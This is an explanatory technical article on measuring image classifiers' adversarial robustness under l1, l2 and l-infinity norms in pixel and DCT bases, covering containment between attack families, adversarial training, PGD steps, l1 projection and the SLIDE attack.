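# Measuring an image classifier's adversarial robustness across l1, l2 and l-infinity norms, in pixels and in the DCT basis

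## Adversarial perturbations, norms and the cosine transform

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its adversarial robustness is the degree to which its labels stay correct when someone deliberately alters the picture too slightly to change what it shows. Researchers measure robustness by attacking the classifier on a set of test images and counting the images it still labels correctly. To define a small change, they choose a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of the change, and a basis, which is the set of coordinates in which to apply the rule. These coordinates may be the pixels or the weights of a set of wave patterns that add up to the image. The count depends heavily on both choices, and a classifier that is robust under one combination often fails under another.

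### The classifier and its attacker

A classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour one. The classifiers here are neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps that depend on adjustable numbers, the weights θ. For an image x, the network computes a probability for every label and outputs the most probable one. A loss function L compares those probabilities with the correct label y and returns a number that is larger when the network does worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training images.

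An attacker uses the same method to raise the loss, changing the image while holding the weights fixed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make a network return a wrong label of their choosing. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, in every network they studied, and named the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly labelled, while changes found by the search, about one sixteenth as large, left none. The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, that causes the model to give the wrong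 output.

The adversarial perturbation, δ, is the difference between the altered image and the original. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, defines it as the δ that maximises L at x + δ, provided that the norm of δ is at most ε and the altered pixels stay between 0 and 1. The limit ε is called the radius, and the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most ε is the ball. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest perturbation that flips the label, which gives a distance for each image. With a fixed radius, the result for each image is whether the label flips, and most published figures report this as a percentage over the whole test set.

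Such figures normally assume a white-box attacker, who has the network and all its weights. This attacker can compute the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel brightens. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the network's answers. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) report in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* that a white-box attack on a large photograph classifier can take as few as ten gradients, while a black-box attack takes 10,000 to 100,000 queries. The white-box assumption is sensible for measuring robustness because it prevents a model from scoring higher merely because the attacker lacks information about it.

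### Three ways to size a perturbation

Write δᵢ for the change to the i-th number of the image. The three norms in common use are

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

If a perturbation brightens the first pixel of a four-pixel grey image by 0.03, darkens the second by 0.04 and leaves the other two unchanged, its l1 norm is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. Its l2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and its l-infinity norm is 0.04.

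An l1 limit restricts the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, which the attacker may concentrate in a few pixels. An l2 limit restricts the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed images. Because the l2 norm squares each change, one large change adds more to it than many small ones with the same total. An l-infinity limit restricts only the largest single change, so the attacker may change every pixel by the full radius at once.

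These differences become large on a real image. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 numbers. Shifting every number by 0.03 produces a perturbation with an l-infinity norm of 0.03, an l2 norm of about 1.66 and an l1 norm of about 92. Shifting a single number by 0.5 produces one where all three norms equal 0.5. An l-infinity radius of 0.03 therefore allows the first perturbation and excludes the second, while an l1 radius of 1 does the reverse.

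Modas calls the norm of a perturbation a proxy for its perceptibility, which is itself subjective. In Modas's example, an l1, an l2 and an l-infinity perturbation of the same photograph each fool a network, and all three are hard for a human observer to spot.

### The same image in cosine patterns

Nothing obliges an attacker to work in pixels. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), best known from the JPEG image format, describes an image by the weights of a fixed set of wave patterns. Multiply each pattern by its weight, or coefficient, add the results, and the original image comes back exactly. For a square image X with d×d pixels and one colour channel, Guo and colleagues give the coefficients as

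$$V_{m,n}=a_m\,a_n\sum_{r=0}^{d-1}\;\sum_{s=0}^{d-1}\cos\left(\frac{(2r+1)\,m\,\pi}{2d}\right)\cos\left(\frac{(2s+1)\,n\,\pi}{2d}\right)X_{r,s},$$

with $a_0=\sqrt{1/d}$ and $a_m=\sqrt{2/d}$ for every other m. The indices r and s pick out a pixel by row and column. The indices m and n, which also run from 0 to d − 1, pick out a pattern. An image of d² pixels has d² coefficients, and a colour image goes through the transform one channel at a time. JPEG cuts the picture into 8×8 blocks first, whereas the formula here takes in the whole image.

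When m and n are both 0, both cosines equal 1, so the pattern is flat and its coefficient is the average brightness times d. Raising n to 1 gives a pattern that fades once from bright to dark across the image, and each further increase in n adds half a wave. When both indices are d − 1, the pattern changes sign from each pixel to the next in both directions and looks like a fine chequerboard. In *Appendix for LEA2*, Qian, He and colleagues arrange the 64 patterns of an 8×8 block in a grid, with the lowest frequency at the top left and the highest at the bottom right, and count the ten nearest the top-left corner as low-frequency.

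The constants a make the transform orthonormal, which means that every pattern has l2 norm 1 and any two different patterns are at right angles. An image and its coefficients therefore have the same l2 norm.

The smallest case shows all of this in a few numbers. With d = 2 and a single row of two pixels, the formula reduces to

$$\begin{pmatrix}v_0\\v_1\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_0\\x_1\end{pmatrix}.$$

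For two pixels, the first DCT coefficient is their sum divided by √2, and the second is their difference divided by √2. Pixel values of 0.8 and 0.6 become 1.4/√2 ≈ 0.990 and 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.141. The Euclidean length is 1 before and after the transform. Applying the same matrix again returns 0.8 and 0.6.

Brightening both pixels by 0.04 changes the DCT coefficients by 0.057 and 0. The l2 norm of this perturbation is 0.057 in both bases, but going from pixels to DCT coefficients raises the l-infinity norm from 0.04 to 0.057 and lowers the l1 norm from 0.08 to 0.057. An l-infinity radius of 0.05 therefore allows this perturbation in pixels but not in the DCT basis. Brightening only the first pixel, by 0.07, exceeds that radius in pixels but not in the DCT basis, where each coefficient changes by just under 0.05. A radius therefore means little without both the norm and the basis. An attack family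 is one choice of basis, norm and radius, together with all the perturbations it allows.

The pair 0.8 and 0.6 also shows why the DCT is a natural basis for pictures. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so nearly all of their content is in their sum rather than their difference. Across a whole image, the DCT similarly puts most of the content in a small number of low-frequency coefficients, which is what JPEG compression relies on.

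Guo and colleagues suspected that classifiers would also respond mainly to low-frequency coefficients, so they confined a white-box attack to the lowest-frequency 1/64 of all coefficients. The attacker could change only 2,352 values instead of 150,528 and still fooled the network on every image, although the mean squared change was about two and a half times that of the unrestricted attack. The low frequencies therefore contain many adversarial perturbations, but limiting the attack to 147 coefficients reduced its success rate to 56%.

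*Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces* (Awasthi, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives two further reasons to attack in the DCT basis. First, pixel perturbations leave a recognisable trace in the DCT coefficients. Some detection systems check for this trace, so an attacker trying to evade them has to consider both the pixels and the coefficients. Second, a perturbation made in the DCT basis can be invisible yet large in pixel l-infinity norm, which puts the perturbed image outside the ball that a pixel-based defence is designed to cover.

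### The robust objective and adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on unaltered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the formula:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, D is the distribution of images and labels, 𝔼 is the average over D, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. For each image, the attacker picks the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, and the trainer then picks the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss. For an attack in pixels, S is a ball of pixel changes. For an attack in the DCT basis, S contains every pixel change whose cosine coefficients lie inside the ball. A worst-case loss close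 to zero would guarantee robustness to perturbations in S, though not to any outside it, because the maximum covers all of S, including perturbations that no known attack would find.

Adversarial training is the practical method for pursuing this objective. At each step, the trainer takes a batch of training images, runs an attack on them against the current network, and updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the originals. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the loss in small steps inside the ball. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem justifies the update because the gradient at the worst perturbation also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, and the attack finds only an approximate worst case, so the support for the method is experimental. Mądry and colleagues found that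 the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. The idea is older than their paper, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that it was impractical at first because every example required a computationally intensive optimisation inside the training loop. Faster attacks removed that obstacle, but the method still requires substantial computation, which grows with the number of attack steps. Adversarial training may also lower accuracy on unaltered images, and a specialist model, trained against only one attack family, tends to do badly against the others.

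### Test images and what the percentages mean

Three labelled image datasets recur in this work. MNIST contains 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, or 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, or 3,072 numbers per image. Tiny ImageNet contains 64×64-pixel colour photographs, or 12,288 numbers per image. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have 10,000 test images, so one percentage point on either test set is 100 images.

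Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a given attack, counting images it originally got wrong as failures. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST in the ordinary way to a natural accuracy of 99.2%, and a one-step attack with an l-infinity radius of 0.3 cut that to 6.4%. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network had a natural accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design with ordinary training. At an l-infinity radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Because a stronger attack can lower robust accuracy even when the network and radius stay the same, the measured figure is an upper bound on the share of images that the network classifies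 correctly under every allowed perturbation.

Each of these figures also covers only one attack family, pixel l-infinity at one radius, and a defender may not know in advance which family a real attacker will use. Awasthi and colleagues combine the three norms with the two bases to get six families. Their harder test counts how many test images a classifier still classifies correctly when the attacker can choose the norm and basis separately for each image.

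## Choosing the attack families and their radii

An extra attack family is worth its computing time only if it includes some perturbation that the other families exclude. Two families can define the same ball, or one family's ball can lie entirely inside another's, so six families may amount to fewer than six distinct tests. Both occur with the radii of Awasthi and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 they used an l-infinity radius of 0.06, an l2 radius of 0.1 and an l1 radius of 7.84, with the same radii for pixels and DCT coefficients. On MNIST the radii were 0.4, 1 and 5. Arithmetic on these radii is enough to identify the redundant families before running any attacks.

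The arithmetic assumes an orthonormal DCT applied to each colour channel separately. The paper does not state how its DCT is scaled. Without the constants a in the formula, each coefficient of a 32×32 channel would be 16 to 32 times as large, so a radius of 0.06 would allow changes only 1/16 to 1/32 as big. The measured l2 accuracies in the two bases almost coincide on CIFAR-10, as they should under an orthonormal transform, but that is indirect evidence. Anyone reproducing the experiment should first confirm the scaling and the separate treatment of channels in the released code.

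### One l2 ball in both bases

Let O be the matrix that turns a list of pixel changes δ into the matching coefficient changes Oδ, and let Oᵀ be the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. Because the transform is orthonormal, OᵀO is the identity matrix. The squared l2 norm of the coefficient changes is then

$$\|O\delta\|_2^2=(O\delta)^\top(O\delta)=\delta^\top O^\top O\,\delta=\delta^\top\delta=\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

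A perturbation's l2 norm is therefore at most ε in pixels exactly when it is at most ε in the DCT basis. In *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) use this fact to prove that the two bases give the same value for the largest l2 distance from an image within which a classifier's label cannot change.

A perturbed image also has to be a valid picture, so attacks clip its pixels to the range from 0 to 1. Awasthi and colleagues do this after converting the perturbed coefficients back into pixels. Because the original pixels already lie in that range, clipping never enlarges a pixel's change and so cannot increase the perturbation's l2 norm. For example, if an attack pushes a pixel from 0.95 to 1.03, clipping brings it back to 1 and reduces the change from 0.08 to 0.05. An l2 attack in either basis can therefore still reach exactly the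 valid images within distance ε of the original.

The pixel l2 and DCT l2 families are thus the same family, and a classifier has the same true robust accuracy on both. Any gap between the two measured values comes from the attacks. An average over all six families counts the l2 ball twice.

### How the l1 and l-infinity balls change

The other two norms do depend on the basis. With two pixels, the changes δ₀ and δ₁ become coefficient changes of (δ₀ + δ₁)/√2 and (δ₀ − δ₁)/√2. The DCT l-infinity ball of radius ε requires both to be at most ε in size, which means

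$$\max\big(|\delta_0+\delta_1|,\;|\delta_0-\delta_1|\big)\le\varepsilon\sqrt2.$$

The left-hand side always equals |δ₀| + |δ₁|, because the sum of the two changes has that size when their signs match, and their difference does when their signs are opposite. The condition is therefore ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε√2, so the DCT l-infinity ball of radius ε is the pixel l1 ball of radius ε√2. For ε = 0.05, the pixel l1 radius is 0.071, which is why brightening one pixel by 0.07 stayed within the DCT l-infinity radius in the earlier two-pixel example, while brightening both by 0.04 did not. By the same reasoning, the DCT l1 ball of radius ε is the pixel l-infinity ball of radius ε/√2.

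This exact swap works only for two pixels. In two dimensions both balls are squares, one rotated 45 degrees from the other, and the transform turns one into the other. In three dimensions the l-infinity ball is a cube with eight corners and the l1 ball is an octahedron with six, so no rotation can make them match. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so its l1 ball has 6,144 corners and its l-infinity ball has 2³⁰⁷².

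A looser version of the swap holds in larger images, where a perturbation concentrated in one basis is spread out in the other. In a 32×32 channel, no cosine pattern has a value larger than 1/16 at any pixel. Changing one coefficient by t therefore changes each pixel by at most t/16, but it changes nearly every pixel in the channel. Conversely, changing one pixel by t changes all 1,024 coefficients, each by at most t/16. The absolute changes in the coefficients add up to about 26.5t, wherever the pixel is.

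At the CIFAR-10 radii, this means the two DCT families allow very different perturbations. In the DCT l-infinity ball, the attacker can change every coefficient of a channel by 0.06 and choose the signs so that all the waves peak at the same pixel. There they add up to 0.06 × 26.5 ≈ 1.6, which is more than the full range from black to white, so clipping reduces the change. In the DCT l1 ball, the attacker can put the whole budget of 7.84 into one wave, which spans the entire channel and changes each pixel by at most 7.84/16 = 0.49.

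Clipping can push an image outside the DCT l1 or DCT l-infinity ball, though never outside the l2 ball. For example, brightening all four pixels of a 2×2 greyscale image by 0.02 changes only the flat coefficient, by 0.04, so the DCT l1 norm of the change is 0.04. If one pixel is already white, clipping cancels its change. The coefficients then change by 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 in size, which raises the l1 norm to 0.06 and puts the image outside the ball of radius 0.04. Because Awasthi and colleagues clip at the end, their DCT l1 and l-infinity attacks can finish outside the stated ball. The limit of 0.49 on any pixel's change still holds, since clipping never enlarges a pixel change.

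### Finding the redundant families

For a perturbation with n numbers, the three norms obey

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\|\delta\|_1\le\sqrt n\,\|\delta\|_2\le n\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

A perturbation's l1 norm is at most √n times its l2 norm, and it reaches that limit when all n changes have the same size. For CIFAR-10, √3072 is 55.43, so a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.1 has an l1 norm of at most 5.54, which is below the l1 radius of 7.84. The same calculation works for the DCT coefficients, because there are also 3,072 of them and their l2 norm is the same. The l2 ball therefore lies inside both l1 balls. If no perturbation in one of the l1 balls causes the classifier to misclassify an image, no perturbation in the l2 ball does either.

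This leaves four distinct constraints, which are l1 and l-infinity, each in pixels and in DCT coefficients. None of the four balls contains another. The table below gives four perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image, each within exactly one of the limits. The values marked "about" are typical for random signs.

| Perturbation | Pixel l-infinity (limit 0.06) | Pixel l1 (limit 7.84) | DCT l-infinity (limit 0.06) | DCT l1 (limit 7.84) |
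|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel value up or down by 0.06 at random | 0.06 | 184 | about 0.2 | about 147 |
| One pixel value raised from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.062 | 26.5 |
| Every coefficient up or down by 0.06 at random | about 0.2 | about 147 | 0.06 | 184 |
| The whole red channel brightened by 0.2 | 0.2 | 205 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The l2 family would need a radius above 7.84/55.43 = 0.141 to be a separate test, because up to that radius every l2 perturbation lies inside the l1 balls. An l2 radius above 2.8 would instead make the pixel l1 family redundant. In a valid image no pixel value can change by more than 1, so the square of each change is no larger than its magnitude, and a pixel l1 norm of 7.84 implies an l2 norm of at most √7.84 = 2.8. At the l2 radius of 0.1, a perturbation spread evenly over the image changes each value by only 0.0018, less than half of one step on the usual brightness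 scale of 0 to 255.

On MNIST the redundancy is different, because each l1 ball fits inside the l-infinity ball of the opposite basis. The l2 ball extends beyond the l1 balls, since an l2 radius of 1 allows l1 norms up to √784 = 28 and the l1 radius is 5. No cosine pattern in a 28×28 image has a value above 2/28, so pixel changes with an l1 norm of 5 move each DCT coefficient by at most 5 × 2/28 = 0.357, which is within the DCT l-infinity radius of 0.4. By the same calculation, DCT changes with an l1 norm of 5 move each pixel by at most 0.357, within the pixel l-infinity radius of 0.4. Both l1 families are therefore redundant, and the six families reduce to three constraints: pixel l-infinity, DCT l-infinity and l2.

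These containments depend on the size of the image as well as on the radii. A Tiny ImageNet image has 12,288 values, so the largest l1 norm in an l2 ball of radius 0.1 is √12288 × 0.1, or about 11.1. With the CIFAR-10 radii, the l2 ball would therefore no longer fit inside the l1 balls. Awasthi and colleagues also ran their attacks on Tiny ImageNet but state no separate radii for it, so the number of distinct families there is uncertain.

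Running an attack on a redundant family can still be useful. Attacks are imperfect searches, so searching a smaller ball, or using other coordinates, may find a perturbation that another search missed. But the attack should count as a second search of perturbations already covered, because it cannot show that the classifier resists a new kind of change.

Containment can also extend a guarantee from one norm to another. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues studied certified robustness, where a proof, rather than the failure of an attack, shows that no perturbation within a radius changes the label. Their method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. It certifies an l2 radius with high probability. Any perturbation with an l-infinity norm of at most ε/√n has an l2 norm of at most ε, so dividing the certified l2 radius by √n gives an l-infinity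 guarantee in either basis.

On CIFAR-10, that division by about 55.4 makes the guaranteed radius much smaller. The team reduced the divisor to 30.22 for the DCT basis by having the classifier use only 200 carefully chosen dimensions of each colour channel. A guaranteed l2 radius of 0.5 then yields a DCT l-infinity radius of 0.0165 instead of 0.0090. Both radii are well below the 0.06 used in the attack experiments, so either certificate would leave most of the 0.06 ball uncovered.

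### Radii in comparable experiments

Other teams chose quite different radii for the same datasets. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used an l-infinity radius of 4/255 and an l1 radius of 2000/255 on CIFAR-10. The numerators are steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, and 2000/255 equals the 7.84 that Awasthi and colleagues used. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, used all three norms, with a larger l2 radius of 0.5. All of these radii apply to pixels scaled to [0,1], and only Awasthi and colleagues also used theirs in the DCT basis.

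| Experiment | Dataset | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 7.84 |
| Maini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | none | 7.84 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | MNIST | 0.4 | 1 | 5 |
| Maini and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 2 | 10 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | MNIST | 0.3 | 2 | 10 |

The l2 family of Maini and colleagues does add to the other two on CIFAR-10. Its perturbations can have l1 norms up to 55.43 × 0.5 = 27.7, more than double the l1 radius of 12, and can change a single value by 0.5, far beyond the l-infinity radius of 0.03. The l-infinity ball reaches l2 norms of 1.66, and the l1 ball can turn twelve values from black to white, for an l2 norm of 3.46. Both exceed the l2 radius of 0.5, so none of the three balls contains another. By the same checks, the shared MNIST radii of 0.3, 2 and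 10 also give three distinct pixel families.

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh left out l2 and kept l1 and l-infinity, the two norms that differ most. They describe the l1 and l-infinity balls as having a near-empty intersection. At their radii, a perturbation within both limits can change at most 500 of the 3,072 values by the full 4/255, whereas the l-infinity limit alone lets the attacker change them all by that much. They also added small rotations and translations of the picture, up to 30 degrees and 3 pixels, which differ even more from the other attacks. These can change many pixel values by a large amount while the picture still shows the same object, so a norm radius describes them poorly. Awasthi and colleagues also tested rotations of up to 30 degrees alongside pixel attacks in a supplementary experiment.

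An attack family can be left off the list if another family on it contains all the same perturbations. For example, an older family used in some MNIST studies limits the number of pixels an attacker may change, but not the size of each change. Since a greyscale pixel can change by at most 1, any perturbation of k pixels has an l1 norm of at most k and so lies within the l1 ball of radius k. For this reason, Maini and colleagues trained against l1 perturbations instead of limits on pixel count.

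They also had to compare results across unequal radii. Beside their own MNIST figures they printed published results for an earlier model, analysis by synthesis. Those results used an l2 radius of 1.5 instead of 2 and a limit of 12 changed pixels instead of an l1 norm of 10. A smaller l2 radius makes the test easier, so the earlier model's l2 accuracy is not directly comparable with the others, as they acknowledge in a note to the table. The radii differ more on CIFAR-10, where Awasthi and colleagues use an l-infinity radius twice that of Maini and colleagues and an l2 radius one fifth as large. Two classifiers tested under these different sets of radii could swap places in a ranking if both were tested under the same set.

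Measuring at many radii is part of the remedy. Maini and colleagues plot robust accuracy against radius for each norm, so readers can compare classifiers at the radius that matters to them. The curve also shows whether a result depends on one conveniently chosen radius. A classifier's accuracy can be high at a radius of 0.03 and collapse just beyond it, which a single percentage would hide. Each additional radius requires another set of attacks.

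The training radius can differ from the test radius. For one MNIST training method that uses perturbed images from all three families at once, Maini and colleagues increased the l1 training radius from 10 to 12 but still tested at 10. With a training radius of 10, the l1 attack was too weak relative to the others, and the resulting classifiers' robustness was unbalanced across the families. Readers therefore need both radii to interpret a published result, especially since this balance also affects the union accuracy.

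### Visibility and the case for the DCT basis

Awasthi and colleagues give 0.03 as the generally accepted limit for invisible l-infinity changes on CIFAR-10. They print attacked images in which some pixels changed by much more than this, as evidence that DCT perturbations can be large in pixels and still be invisible. Such cases are easy to produce, because a random change of 0.06 in every coefficient changes a typical pixel by about 0.06 and a few by about 0.2.

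Awasthi, Jain and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which changes that are small in every pixel are still visible. They added random changes to k randomly chosen DCT coefficients of CIFAR-10 images, scaled to keep each image within 0.09 of the original in pixel l-infinity norm. With k = 1, the whole change went into a single wave and was visible. It became harder to see as k grew and the change spread over more coefficients. They also attacked a classifier in pixels with the same l-infinity limit and described the resulting changes as imperceptible.

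The two experiments are good evidence that a small pixel l-infinity distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for invisibility, but much weaker evidence for any particular radius. Both papers rely on a small set of printed images, each only 32 pixels wide, and neither includes a test on human viewers. Their statements about where visibility begins are also hard to reconcile, since one gives 0.03 as the accepted pixel limit and the other calls adversarial changes of up to 0.09 imperceptible. The paper that gives the 0.03 limit uses a pixel l-infinity radius of 0.06, twice that limit, in its main CIFAR-10 experiment.

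Another difficulty is that Awasthi and colleagues used equal radii in the two bases, although people see changes in some directions better than in others. At the l-infinity radius of 0.06, an attacker who changes one DCT coefficient moves each pixel by at most 0.06/16 = 0.004, about one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The same radius in pixels lets an attacker brighten the entire picture by 15 steps. The argument for equal radii is geometric. An orthonormal transform only rotates or reflects a ball, so the pixel and DCT balls of the same norm and radius have the same shape and volume and reach equally far in l2 distance.

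For l1 the mismatch is reversed. A radius of 7.84 in pixels can turn seven values from black to white, leaving seven coloured specks. In the DCT basis it can brighten a whole colour channel by 7.84/32 = 0.245, or 62 steps, which visibly tints the entire image. The single waves that Awasthi, Jain and colleagues found visible moved pixels by at most 0.09, and the DCT l1 family allows waves more than five times as strong. The two l1 families also no longer have the same maximum l2 norm once the pixels have to stay between 0 and 1. Valid pixel l1 perturbations have l2 norms of at most 2.8, as calculated above, while tinting one channel by 0.245 gives an l2 norm of 7.84 and can still produce a valid picture.

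If robust accuracy is lower against DCT l1 than against pixel l1, the classifier may be weak against perturbations in the DCT basis, or the DCT radius may only be less restrictive. The comparison is valid for the two stated balls, but it does not support the claim that DCT perturbations are more dangerous than pixel perturbations of equal visibility.

Shrinking the DCT l1 radius until every pixel change is small does not solve the problem, because the DCT family would then test nothing that the pixel l-infinity family had not already covered. To keep each pixel within 0.03 of its original value, the radius would have to be about 16 × 0.03 = 0.48, which puts the whole DCT l1 ball inside the pixel l-infinity ball of radius 0.03. Choosing a radius that gives a useful test with hard-to-see changes requires people to look at the perturbed pictures, or a measure that predicts what they would see.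 The limit may also have to differ between fine and broad waves. JPEG stores fine waves less precisely because viewers notice errors in them less, whereas a single DCT radius applies the same limit to both.

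## Running the attacks in pixels and in DCT coefficients

PGD, the standard attack, raises the classifier's loss inside the ball as follows:

1. Start with δ = 0 or a random perturbation inside the ball.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add a step v to δ.
4. If δ is now outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point of the ball.
5. Clip the pixels of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1, and return to the gradient calculation.

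After a set number of rounds, the evaluator runs the classifier on x + δ and checks the label. The norm determines the best step and the nearest point of the ball, and the basis determines whether the attacker steps and projects in pixels or in DCT coefficients.

### The steepest step for each norm

When the attacker adds a small step v, the loss changes by about v·g, the sum of the products vᵢgᵢ. The best step of limited size solves

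$$\max_v\; v\cdot g\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|v\|\le\alpha,$$

where α is the step size and the norm is usually the one that defines the ball. Maini and colleagues explain why attackers do not simply add the gradient itself. At the original image it is typically too small for efficient progress, whereas the solution to this problem always has size α.

Under the l-infinity norm, each vᵢ can independently take any value from −α to α. The attacker can therefore maximise every product vᵢgᵢ by choosing vᵢ = α·sign(gᵢ), which raises the loss by about α‖g‖₁.

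Under the l2 norm, v·g equals ‖v‖₂‖g‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between v and g. For a step of length α, this product is largest when v points in the same direction as g, so the best step is v = αg/‖g‖₂, which raises the loss by about α‖g‖₂.

For the l1 norm, the answer follows from a chain of inequalities:

$$v\cdot g\;\le\;\sum_i|v_i|\,|g_i|\;\le\;\max_i|g_i|\,\sum_i|v_i|\;\le\;\alpha\max_i|g_i|.$$

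The attacker reaches the upper limit by changing only the coordinate with the largest gradient, moving it by α in the direction of that gradient's sign.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient is (3, 1) and α = 1. The l-infinity step is (1, 1), with a predicted rise in loss of 4. The l2 step is (0.95, 0.32), with a predicted rise of 3.16, and the l1 step is (1, 0), with a predicted rise of 3.

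### Returning to the ball

If a step moves the perturbation δ outside the ball of radius ε, projection replaces it with the nearest point in the ball, measured by Euclidean distance. For the l-infinity ball, projection clips every coordinate of δ to the range from −ε to ε. For the l2 ball, it multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂.

The l1 projection takes more work. It subtracts the same amount η from the size of every coordinate, sets any coordinate smaller than η to zero, and keeps the signs of the rest. The difficulty is finding the η that leaves a total of exactly ε. Duchi and colleagues published an efficient method in 2008, which sorts the sizes |δᵢ| into decreasing order γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ … ≥ γₙ and computes

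$$\rho=\max\Big\{j:\;\gamma_j-\frac1j\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{j}\gamma_r-\varepsilon\Big)>0\Big\},\qquad \eta=\frac1\rho\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{\rho}\gamma_r-\varepsilon\Big).$$

Here ρ is the number of coordinates that stay above zero. The projected perturbation has coordinates sign(δᵢ)·max(|δᵢ| − η, 0).

For δ = (0.1, −0.5, 0.9) and ε = 1, the l1 norm of δ is 1.5, and its absolute values in descending order are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The expression in the condition for ρ equals 1.0 for j = 1, 0.3 for j = 2 and −0.07 for j = 3, so ρ = 2 and η = (1.4 − 1)/2 = 0.2. The projection is (0, −0.3, 0.7), whose l1 norm is 1. If δ were inside the ball, η could be negative and the formula would enlarge the perturbation, so the attacker should apply it only when δ is outside the ball.

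Two published versions of this routine need correcting. In the appendix by Maini and colleagues, the last line has the sorted size γᵢ where |δᵢ| belongs. Following it literally would turn the example into (0.7, −0.3, 0), with the largest change on the wrong pixel. In the code that Tramèr and Boneh released, the search for ρ stops one place too late, which makes η slightly too small. The example then becomes (0, −0.33, 0.73), with an l1 norm of 1.07 instead of 1. The excess is always less than the correct η when at least one coordinate drops to zero, so it should have little effect on a real image. Checking the norm of every finished perturbation would still catch such errors and add almost no computation.

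In pixels, the attacker also has to keep each pixel value in the valid range. The l-infinity ball and the valid range both limit each pixel separately, so clipping to both gives the nearest point that satisfies both. For l1 and l2, projecting onto the ball and then clipping to the valid range also satisfies both limits, because clipping only shrinks pixel changes. But the result may not be the nearest such point, and the perturbation may be smaller than the radius allows.

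### Sparse l1 steps with SLIDE

A pure l1 step changes one number in the image, so 20 steps change at most 20 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. An l-infinity step changes all 3,072 and requires the same full gradient calculation. Large l1 steps are unreliable because the gradient predicts the loss well only for small changes, and with α near 1 a single step can take a pixel from black to white. Small steps follow the gradient more closely but need many more rounds to use up the radius.

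The attack can also get stuck. If the largest gradient is at a white pixel and points towards brightening it, the step pushes the pixel above 1 and clipping returns it to 1. The image is unchanged, so the next gradient is the same, and the attack repeats the step until it runs out of rounds.

Tramèr and Boneh designed SLIDE to deal with both problems. Besides the radius ε, it takes a step size γ and a percentile q. Starting from r = 0, each round works as follows:

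1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + r.
2. Set gᵢ to zero for every pixel that cannot move in the direction its gradient favours, because it is already at 0 or 1.
3. Find the threshold P_q(|g|), the value below which q percent of the gradient sizes |gᵢ| lie.
4. Set eᵢ = sign(gᵢ) wherever |gᵢ| reaches the threshold, and eᵢ = 0 elsewhere.
5. Replace r with r + γe/‖e‖₁.
6. Project r onto the l1 ball if it is outside, and clip the pixels.

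On CIFAR-10, a percentile of 99 normally selects 31 of the 3,072 values. Each entry of e is then 1, −1 or 0, so ‖e‖₁ = 31. Dividing by this norm makes the l1 norm of the whole step equal to γ, and each selected value moves by γ/31. The attack has to remove blocked pixels before applying the threshold, because otherwise some of the 31 selected values would belong to pixels that clipping immediately puts back.

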